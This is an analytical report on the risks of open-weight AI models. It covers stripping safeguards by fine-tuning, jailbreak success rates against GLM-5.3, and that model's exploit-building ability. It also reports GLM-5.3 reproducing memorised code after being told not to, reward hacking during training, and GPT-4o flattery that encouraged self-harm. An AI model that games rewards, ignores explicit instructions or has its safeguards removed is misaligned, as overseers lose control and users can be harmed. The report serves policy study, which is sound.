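The developer of a closed model receives every request its customers send. After an attack, it can search old records, connect several accounts to one group and see what the attackers were trying to do. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this had discouraged attackers from relying on closed models, since discovery could expose their methods and targets. With GLM-5.2, they could run a capable model on eight data-centre graphics cards without any outside company seeing their requests.

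Victims also rarely see which model, if any, an attacker used. They can examine the attacker's traffic and any files left behind, but Claude, Kimi or a person could have produced similar commands. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones. If the developers of the closed models detect 30 of the attacks made with them, and investigators can name the model in 2 of the attacks made with open ones, the public record will contain fifteen times as many attacks with closed models, though the true numbers are equal.

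Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, notes that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. The cases Anthropic misses may therefore be the more serious ones. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets already sell modified models and AI hacking services.

The low number of known cases is poor evidence that hidden attacks with open models are rare, though none of this shows that they are common. Attacks can be counted without identifying the model used, but the totals cannot show what caused a change. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, the same month that Artex appeared, and criminals could also buy stolen access to better closed models. Any of these could have contributed to the rise that the NCSC saw from September.

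### Fraud and sexual images

Some harms are already common and require far less capable models than the best ones. Criminals use AI to write convincing messages, invent identities and keep up long conversations with victims. One case in Anthropic's report is a network of fake dating apps built to cheat their users. Saxe expects criminals to use modified open models to run romance and investment scams with little human supervision.

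Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that open image generators added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people. A new release can lead to more victims even if it is no better than the last, so the lag between open and closed models gives people almost no protection from this abuse.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Supporters of open models often argue that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, because honest users outnumber criminals. In software, defenders do have one great advantage, because a program's maker can send one fix to every user if it finds a flaw first.

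AI has made this work much faster. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Linux fixed more than a thousand in a single month. Glasswing is evidence that a powerful model can help defenders, but its members had restricted access to a closed model, so it supports giving defenders a head start more than it supports publishing weights. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models.

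Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in is better evidence for open weights, because a closed model had refused to help. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replied that this was overstated. According to The Next Web, he said that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

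Papadatos has the stronger argument for now. A fix protects nobody until people install it, and the Firefox experiment showed that an open model can turn the fix itself into a guide for attackers. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready and deliver them faster, though they make no claim about which side will gain more overall. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, said in September that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could, and that automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake can usually try again, but a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's records could harm patients.

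Saxe accepts that open models help attackers but concludes that, since criminals already have them, defenders should also get wider access to the best closed models. This is a good argument for expanding programmes like Glasswing, but not for letting anyone download the next, more capable model.

The effects so far have been smaller than some people feared. In early October 2026, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April, because an open model had since reached a similar level and little had changed. By the end of the month, after a wave of serious flaws came to light, Lambert was less comfortable with the word "fine". He now expected an expensive period of adjustment, though not a collapse. Less than four weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks. Large software companies may be safer after the adjustment, but small organisations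 that are slow to install updates are the most likely to suffer in the meantime.

Biology is less favourable to defenders than software is, because a vaccine takes far longer than a software fix to develop and distribute. Attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill that they can't download, which may stop most of them, but defenders can't respond as quickly to one who succeeds.

Defenders in biology also have less need of unrestricted models. Laboratories can use open models for ordinary research, but few people who monitor outbreaks or check synthetic DNA orders need a model that will explain to anyone how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Institutions could give that help to vetted scientists through a closed service. The claim that wide access favours defenders is therefore plausible for software in the long run but has little support for the most dangerous parts of biology.

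## Which safety claims can the developer of an open model support?

Developers who publish a model's weights usually also publish a safety claim, which says that the model, or the way they are releasing it, keeps some risk acceptably low. Most of these claims are of four kinds, and an open release affects each kind differently.

| The developer's claim | After people download the weights | How outsiders can check it |
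|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Can stay true, if the ability is hard to add | Alter a copy and test it |
| The model refuses harmful requests | True of the original version, but perhaps not of altered copies | Send requests to the original and to altered copies |
| Our service detects and blocks misuse | True only of the developer's own service | Mostly by relying on the developer's records |
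| We tested the model and disclosed the results | Stays true | Read the results and repeat the tests |

The claim "this model has strong safeguards" is vague because it might mean that the model refuses harmful requests, that the company watches its customers, or both. Neither will stop a determined attacker who has the weights. To claim that the model is safe even against such an attacker, the developer needs to show that it lacks the dangerous ability.

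Even that claim can't cover every possible change. With enough data, chips and time, people could train almost any model to do almost anything, until they had in effect built a new one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes burdensome. A precise claim therefore puts a limit on the attacker's effort:

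A(B) < T

Here A(B) is the highest level of dangerous ability that someone could get out of the model by spending B on altering it, and T is the level at which that ability becomes a serious threat. When B is zero, the claim covers only the version the developer released. A developer who has tested nothing else cannot say what a criminal gang with $10,000 could do. And because nobody can take back the weights once they are released, the claim has to hold for years, during which computing may get cheaper and attackers may find better methods.

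### OpenAI's test of an altered gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to support a claim of this sort before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company deliberately made more dangerous versions of the model and tested both them and the version it planned to release.

OpenAI tested altered versions of its model because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. A model that declines to answer questions about pathogens may score close to zero on a biology test even though the knowledge is in its weights. An attacker would remove the refusals, so a test of the original would underestimate the danger. OpenAI trained the altered versions to comply with requests and to perform as well as possible on risky tasks in biology and hacking. Few criminal groups have anything like OpenAI's staff or computing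 power, so if the company could not train the model to a dangerous level, most such groups probably couldn't either.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below "High", the level of ability at which its safety framework calls for extra safeguards. The altered model may have been slightly more capable in biology than the open-weight models then available, but it was not a substantial advance. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even this version fell short of "High" in both fields, and the company published the weights.

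OpenAI was right to compare its model with both o3 and other open models. The first comparison is evidence about whether the model reaches an absolute threshold, and the second is evidence about marginal risk, meaning how much risk the release adds beyond that of existing open models.

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method, including METR and SecureBio, two organisations that study dangerous AI abilities. By OpenAI's account, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

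Some objections remain. OpenAI set the threshold, trained the altered models, graded them and made the decision. It understandably did not publish the altered weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly, although anyone can run a similar one on the public weights. The comparison with other open models depends on a baseline that shifts as new models are released. The result also dates from August 2025, and although the gpt-oss weights have not changed since then, the software that people can build around them has improved a great deal.

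Still, OpenAI tested the kind of model an attacker would use, which is more informative than reporting how often the original model refuses. However, this approach can only justify releasing a model that turns out to be too weak to be dangerous, so the developer of a more capable model has to support its safety claim another way.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can keep a capable model from learning a particular subject by filtering its training text. Software finds and deletes material on, for example, the biology of dangerous pathogens before training begins. If a model is instead trained to refuse, the knowledge is still in its weights and an attacker can recover it. Filtering leaves much less to recover, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject.

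*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. A search that took little computing flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a small AI classifier could then examine only those documents more closely. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

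The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the main training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering therefore gives less protection against an attacker who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them. The experiment also measured only knowledge, which is just part of what a person would need to cause harm.

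It is also unclear how well the method works on much larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues point out that larger models may learn more from each example, so they may need a stricter filter. A stricter filter can also remove more harmless documents. As an invented example, if a billion documents include 100,000 dangerous ones, a filter that catches 99% of those but also removes 5% of the harmless documents would leave 1,000 dangerous documents and discard about 50 million harmless ones. The developer may not learn that 1,000 was too many until the end of a long and expensive training run. O'Brien's team accepted the loss of many harmless documents to keep the filtering cheap.

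Filtering seems to work better against some dangers than others. In their review of the research, Casper and colleagues conclude that removing the data for a whole field of science or engineering can give durable protection, but that removing data on a narrower scientific topic, or removing toxic language to make a model permanently polite, does not. They also report that a filter OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. The reasons for these differences are hard to identify because developers' published descriptions of their models often omit how much data they filtered or how much computing they used to do it. O'Brien and Casper led both *Deep Ignorance* and this review, so they were partly assessing their own work when they judged filtering favourably.

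Hacking is a particularly difficult case because fixing a security flaw requires understanding how someone could exploit it. A model's developer therefore can't easily remove the knowledge that helps attackers without also removing what defenders need. Many biologists don't need a model to include information about the most dangerous pathogens, but a model with no information about security flaws would be bad at programming.

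### Making a model harder to alter

Researchers have also tried to train models to resist harmful fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined several of these defences and found that evaluations could make them look much more durable than they were. A defence that withstands one set of attacks may fail when somebody changes the details of the attack. A developer who says that a model "resists tampering" should therefore report how many kinds of alteration it tried and how much effort went into each, because the claim is incomplete without that information.

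A later approach divides the model into parts during training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) set aside a group of weights for one subject. When the model trained on text that a classifier had assigned to that subject, only those weights changed. After training, the researchers deleted those weights, which removed most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

They tested this method on a small model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. When the classifier made mistakes, as all classifiers do, the method was better than ordinary filtering at removing biology while preserving other knowledge. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did for a model that had undergone "unlearning", further training meant to suppress what a model already knows.

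Seven times as many steps on a small model may still take little compute, so the method is some way from being a safeguard for a model like Kimi K3. But a developer could use it to make two versions of a model from a single training run. It could offer the complete version to vetted scientists on its own service and publish the version with the missing part. The developer could then claim that the public version lacks a dangerous ability, while vetted scientists could still use that ability.

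### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The 22 authors include people from Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute as well as universities. They left out anything that a user with the weights can trivially switch off, such as a filter on the model's answers, and sorted what remained into five areas:

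- choosing training data so that a model does not learn harmful abilities;
- training methods that make a model resist tampering or forget what it has learned;
- tests of how dangerous a model becomes after someone alters it;
- ways of releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can change its plans before the weights are public;
- tools for tracing where a model came from and how people are using it.

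In the first area, they ask how filtering can work across many languages and across images as well as text, and whether a dangerous ability can emerge from entirely harmless data. Language models sometimes work out general facts from scattered pieces of information, so a model might reconstruct something that no single document in its training data contained. No theory yet predicts when this will happen, so a developer cannot prove that a model lacks an ability by pointing to the data removed from training, and has to test the finished model too.

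The tracing tools in the last area matter because many parties often handle an open-weight model. One company may train it, another fine-tune it, a third compress it, and someone in another country build it into a product. Any of them could accidentally introduce a harmful behaviour or weaken a safeguard. The original developer's claims don't describe these later versions, and it may be hard even to tell which model a product contains. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers need to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights.

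### Monitoring stops at the developer's servers

A company can keep a promise to monitor for misuse only on its own machines. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model that Casper and colleagues recorded as having more than 3 million downloads a month.

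A commercial host that runs an open-weight model can check who its customers are and block those who abuse the service, much as OpenAI can. If a host does this, the safety claim is the host's, and a customer it turns away can go to another host or rent a machine to run the model. The developer can fairly say that its own service has strong protections, but it misleads people if it cites them as a reason why publishing the weights is safe.

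### What Z.ai said about GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a good case for comparing these claims with evidence, because several independent groups tested it within about two months of its release. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because it considered the model highly capable of finding and exploiting security flaws. Its security partners got access first.

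Z.ai published figures to support the warning. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming known flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly more than the 83.8% that Z.ai reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored well below Mythos 5, with 54.4% compared with 78.0%, according to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen.

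Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise in simulated environments and rewarding it when it succeeded. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's ability to build attacks improved more than Z.ai had intended. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4%, although the two models have the same design and Z.ai only trained the older one further. Filtering the training text would probably not have prevented this, because the model learned much of the skill through practice.

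Z.ai also said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the flaws were of critical or high severity. It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". In the same post, it admitted that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or used the model.

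OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days later that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the versions of their models that are best at hacking, whereas Z.ai's restrictions were temporary.

They also had a gap, because Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, while the full model's weights were still on hold. Flash's licence allows almost any use. Anthropic later found that Flash could turn a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40.

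### What the outside tests found

Vonk (2026) writes in *Open weights, no brakes* that altered versions of the full model were online within days of its release. Vonk is a Dutch blogger who usually recommends open models.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. CAISI's ExploitBench results can be compared with Z.ai's own. The 32% figure for Kimi K3 comes from the joint British and American test in July.

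| Model | ExploitBench score from Z.ai | ExploitBench score from government testers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 61.1% |
| Best American model in the comparison | 78.0% | 100% |

The government testers may not have scored every model the same way, and the best American model may not be the same one in both columns. But the figures for the Chinese models are fairly close, and Z.ai did not exaggerate GLM-5.3's score. Z.ai did make the American lead look smaller than CAISI found. On ExploitGym, another test that CAISI used, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best American model scored 44.4%.

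Twelve days later, Anthropic published a more alarming account by its researchers Fasano and colleagues, who concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a full working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

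The two assessments are more consistent than they seem. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment and about 12% in Anthropic's, but Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts at each flaw and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. Their conclusions are also similar. Mythos Preview was between four and five months old when Z.ai published the weights, so "nearly as good as Mythos Preview" and "about four months behind" describe almost the same position. Anthropic chose a comparison that made GLM-5.3 look close to the frontier, while CAISI compared it with the best American models.

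Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's refusals in a simulated setting with three approaches. The model complied 64%, 92% and 100% of the time, whereas the approaches that Anthropic could try on its own protected Claude models failed. As shipped, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. A copy that Anthropic altered refused between 2% and 12% of them and did no worse on science questions. The alteration cost about $4,400 in computing, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200.

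In late October the security company Irregular reported its own results for the weights that Z.ai had officially released. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the most Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In each attack the model had to choose a route into a network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

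A model's memory of its training data also affects how people should read such scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code remembered from training helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the planted flaw by noticing what has changed. This broke no rules, but when Irregular explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway and reached the right answers that way.

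Japan's AI Safety Institute completed the series on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

### Which of Z.ai's claims held

Z.ai was right about the model's abilities. The Japanese institute confirmed the large improvement at building attacks, and the American centre confirmed that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models of its time. The CyberGym score deserves less confidence because the test uses known flaws, and Irregular's results suggest that a model may do well on such a test partly by remembering the code. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the ranking may be about right even if every score is too high. Memory is less likely to explain the flaws that Z.ai says its models discovered, if they really were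 new, but the total of 2,400 is the company's own count.

However, these were claims that the model had a dangerous ability, and Z.ai could not have claimed that the model lacked one. GLM-5.3 would have failed the comparison that OpenAI made for gpt-oss, because it was substantially better at hacking than every earlier open model. The case for releasing it had to rest on safeguards, or on the argument that defenders would gain more than attackers.

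The shipped model's safeguards blocked most plainly harmful requests, but the model attempted all 13 of Irregular's attacks, probably because nobody mentioned a crime, which is also why GLM-5.2 had built exploits for CAISI. In the formula, the claim that GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests stops being true at around B = $1,200. That is a small sum for a criminal group, and most people who use an altered copy will pay nothing because somebody else has already posted one online.

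Anthropic described GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" and did not mention Z.ai's two-week delay. Vonk observes that both accounts can be true, because Z.ai may have strengthened refusals that people could then remove. Anthropic's wording is accurate about the result but unfair to Z.ai's effort. GLM-5.3 is also more useful for defending a company's network if it does not refuse requests, as Hugging Face found with GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

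Z.ai did control access for a time, at least to the full model, and was honest about when that control would end. Two weeks was enough time to warn some partners and begin fixing flaws, but not to get those fixes installed around the world.

Outsiders can say least about Z.ai's safety testing. They can use the weights to measure what GLM-5.3 does, but not to learn which tests Z.ai ran during the delay, what it changed as a result, or what finding would have led it to cancel the release. DeepLearning.AI reports that Z.ai studied how its model exploited loopholes to earn rewards during training, and tried to prevent it. Irregular still found GLM-5.3 breaking explicit rules to reach correct answers. Z.ai may have reduced the problem without solving it, but outsiders could check this only with its test results from before and after the attempted fix.

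## How do scorecards and the public weigh openness against safety?

Outsiders learned a great deal about what GLM-5.3 could do, but very little about how Z.ai decided it was ready to release. Two of the published scorecards that compare companies on this sort of conduct cover many of the same companies. Open-weight developers do badly on the one that grades safety practice, but do better than closed developers on average on the one that counts disclosures.

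### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded the safety practices of nine AI companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026, about two months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. They used company documents, test results and news reports, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. They then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

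- risk assessment: whether the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders test them before release;
- current harms: the models' scores on safety tests, and the company's record on safeguards, privacy, military work and serious incidents;
- safety frameworks: the company's published rules for identifying and handling serious risks;
- existential safety: its plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
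- governance and accountability: its legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers;
- information sharing: what it tells the public and governments, and its stance on safety laws.

Each reviewer graded the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

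| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
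| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of their best models, and their overall scores average 0.56. The other six companies average 1.63. Meta and Alibaba have also published the weights of some models, but they are among the six because the institute judged them mainly on closed models, Muse Spark and Qwen 3.5 Max.

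### Is the index unfair to open-weight developers?

In a statement to Axios, reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said that the scorecard's method penalises open-source efforts like its own. It argued that businesses using its models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them, and can add the safety controls their situation requires. It also called "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" a risk, and said that open models are a check on it.

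The objection has some basis. One of the nine indicators under current harms is whether a company stops people from removing safeguards by fine-tuning. A company can do this by keeping its weights private. If it publishes them, it needs safeguards that resist tampering, which nobody yet knows how to make reliable. The institute found no such safeguards at Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

The institute also counted the same decision in a developer's favour under user privacy, where it considered whether customers could run the company's best model on their own machines. Nobody outside the panel can tell how much either indicator affected the grades, because the reviewers chose their own weightings and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

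Most of the other indicators have little to do with how a company releases its models. The table shows some indicators that are hard for an open-weight developer to satisfy and some that any developer could.

| What the institute looked for | Can a developer that publishes its best weights provide it? | What the institute found at Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against fine-tuning that removes safeguards | Not reliably, with current methods | None |
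| Hidden marks in AI-generated text | Only on its own service | None |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Yes | No mention of any |
| Testing by outside experts before release | Yes | No public mention |
| Rewards for people who report flaws | Yes | No public programme |
| A published safety framework | Yes | None |
| A published whistleblower policy | Yes | None |
| Answers to the institute's survey | Yes | No response |

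A developer that cannot withdraw its model can only partly meet a few more indicators, such as the one on responding to serious incidents. But OpenAI published the results of its tests for dangerous abilities on its open model gpt-oss, so openness does not explain why Mistral has published nothing similar.

The fine-tuning indicator can't have lowered Mistral's total score by more than half a point. If the reviewers had ignored it and given Mistral a B− for current harms, the best grade any company received in that domain, Mistral's total would be at most 0.83, because a B− is worth less than 3.0 points and the domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. Mistral could then pass DeepSeek and xAI, but it would still be behind Alibaba and Z.ai.

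Z.ai also published its best model's weights without tamper-resistant safeguards, but the reviewers still gave it a C− for current harms, only slightly below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One reason may be its results on AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 refused 94%, more than any other model in the comparison. DeepSeek's V4 refused 78% and Mistral Large 3 40%.

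Mistral's argument about customers is strongest against tests like this one, which cover the model alone. They will make a carefully built product look less safe than it is. A bank that builds a chatbot can add its own filter, and in August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight program for detecting unsafe content. But someone who downloads the model to commit fraud will leave the filter out, so Mistral can't claim that every copy is protected.

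Mistral may also do more than it discloses. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or discloses too little. But its survey gave companies a chance to fill the gaps, and Mistral didn't answer it. "We reached out many, many times," said Max Tegmark, the institute's president, according to an AFP report published by eNCA, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. The five companies that answered took the top five places, perhaps because their answers supplied evidence or because companies with more to show were more willing to reply.

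In explaining the grades, the Future of Life Institute quotes no reviewer who faulted Mistral for publishing weights. The institute recommends that Mistral publish a safety framework, improve its weak test results and take extreme risks more seriously, noting that the company's leaders tend to play them down. Mistral could follow all of these recommendations and keep its weights public.

Mistral's point about concentrated power is harder to dismiss. The institute itself lists concentration of power among the real harms that its tests do not capture, so if Mistral's releases do reduce the influence of a few large companies, the index does not count that in its favor. This is a good reason not to treat the grade as a judgment of whether Mistral benefits society, but it does not rebut the criticism of how Mistral handles risk.

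### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed about their main AI models. Each company could earn one point on each of 100 indicators, and publishing a model's weights earned only one point. Of the indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles problems after release.

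Seven companies prepared their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, partly with an AI agent. Two researchers separately scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then challenge its score or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

Even after those corrections, the average was only 41, down from 58 in 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the team had replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

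Five of the 13 developers had published the weights of their main model: IBM (95), AI21 Labs (66), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26). The eight closed developers were Writer (72), Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), Mistral (18), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). The open-weight developers had a higher average score but a lower median, so the size and direction of the difference depend on how the two groups are compared.

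| Comparison | Open-weight developers | Closed developers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50 | 35 |
| Average without IBM | 39 | 35 |
| Average with Mistral counted as open-weight | 45 | 37 |
| Median (the middle score) | 32 | 37 |
| Average of companies with a consumer app | 30 | 28 |

IBM accounts for most of the difference, and leaving it out cuts the gap from 15 points to 4. It earned every available point for data, computing and the other inputs to its model, and only IBM released code for both training and running the model. IBM may have risked less by disclosing this much. It put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, a small sum compared with what the leading companies spend.

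A company's customers may affect its score more than its release policy does. IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask what is in a product before they build on it. Writer, which keeps its weights closed, also sells to businesses and came second overall. Among the nine companies with consumer apps, the open-weight developers were barely ahead. Among the four that sell only to businesses, they led by 81 to 56, but two companies on each side are too few to show much.

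Wan and colleagues counted Mistral as closed because its main model at the time, Mistral Medium 3, was available only through a service. The company earned none of the 34 points for disclosing what went into the model, and its total score fell by 37 points in a year. Mistral has since published the weights of Mistral Large 3, but Liesenfeld still judged the model not very open. Mistral's argument that outsiders can scrutinise its models would be stronger if the company disclosed more about how it made them.

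### The same companies on both scorecards

Eight companies appear in both indexes. Z.ai is missing from the transparency index because it didn't reply to the researchers' invitation. The ranks below cover only these eight.

| Company | Safety score and rank | Model judged for safety | Transparency score and rank | Model judged for transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1st) | Claude Opus 4.7, closed | 46 (1st) | Claude 4, closed |
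| OpenAI | 2.28 (2nd) | GPT-5.5, closed | 35 (3rd) | o3, closed |
| Google | 2.01 (3rd) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, closed | 41 (2nd) | Gemini 2.5, closed |
| Meta | 1.32 (4th) | Muse Spark, closed | 31 (5th) | Llama 4, open-weight |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (5th) | Qwen 3.5 Max, closed | 26 (6th) | Qwen 3, open-weight |
| xAI | 0.65 (6th) | Grok 4, closed | 14 (8th) | Grok 3, closed |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (7th) | V4, open-weight | 32 (4th) | R1, open-weight |
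| Mistral | 0.33 (8th) | Mistral Large 3, open-weight | 18 (7th) | Mistral Medium 3, closed |

Anthropic comes first in both rankings, and most of the other companies move by no more than one place between them. The rankings are similar partly because the safety reviewers also gave credit for disclosure and could seldom grade what a company had kept secret.

DeepSeek's rank changes the most, from seventh for safety to fourth for transparency. It earned 4 of the 9 points for disclosures about computing, the most of the eight companies, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral earned none. But for disclosures about risks, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 3 of 5 points, DeepSeek earned 1, and Alibaba, Mistral and xAI earned none. A researcher who wants to know how a company built its model would therefore rank DeepSeek first, while a hospital that wants evidence about risks before it relies on a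 model would start with Anthropic or OpenAI.

DeepSeek also earned none of the 7 points for monitoring after release. Most of these points were for things a developer can do even if it can't monitor downloaded copies, such as providing a way to report flaws, promising not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith, and having a procedure for reporting misuse. IBM publishes its weights and earned all 7.

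Only DeepSeek was open-weight in both comparisons. Meta and Alibaba switched from open-weight to closed models, and Mistral did the opposite. Meta rose from sixth in the previous edition of the safety index to fourth as it moved to a closed model, but it had also published a more detailed safety framework and a long report on its tests of Muse Spark. The reviewers praised the framework, and Meta could have published both documents alongside open weights.

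### What readers and voters hear about open models

News reports on the safety index mostly focused on the leading closed developers. Axios led with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakening their earlier safety pledges, and raised openness only near the end, when it quoted Mistral. It also warned readers that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

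AFP drew more attention to openness. eNCA explained that Mistral makes open models and grouped DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai as Chinese developers of open models that ranked in the bottom half. A reader could easily conclude that openness had lowered their grades. The article didn't mention that the reviewers had judged Alibaba mainly on a closed model, and it swapped the rankings of Z.ai, which came fifth, and DeepSeek, which came eighth.

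eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* gave readers more help with the grades. It explained that they are averages of expert opinions rather than the results of an audit, and that a company with a strong score for disclosure may still have a model that behaves badly.

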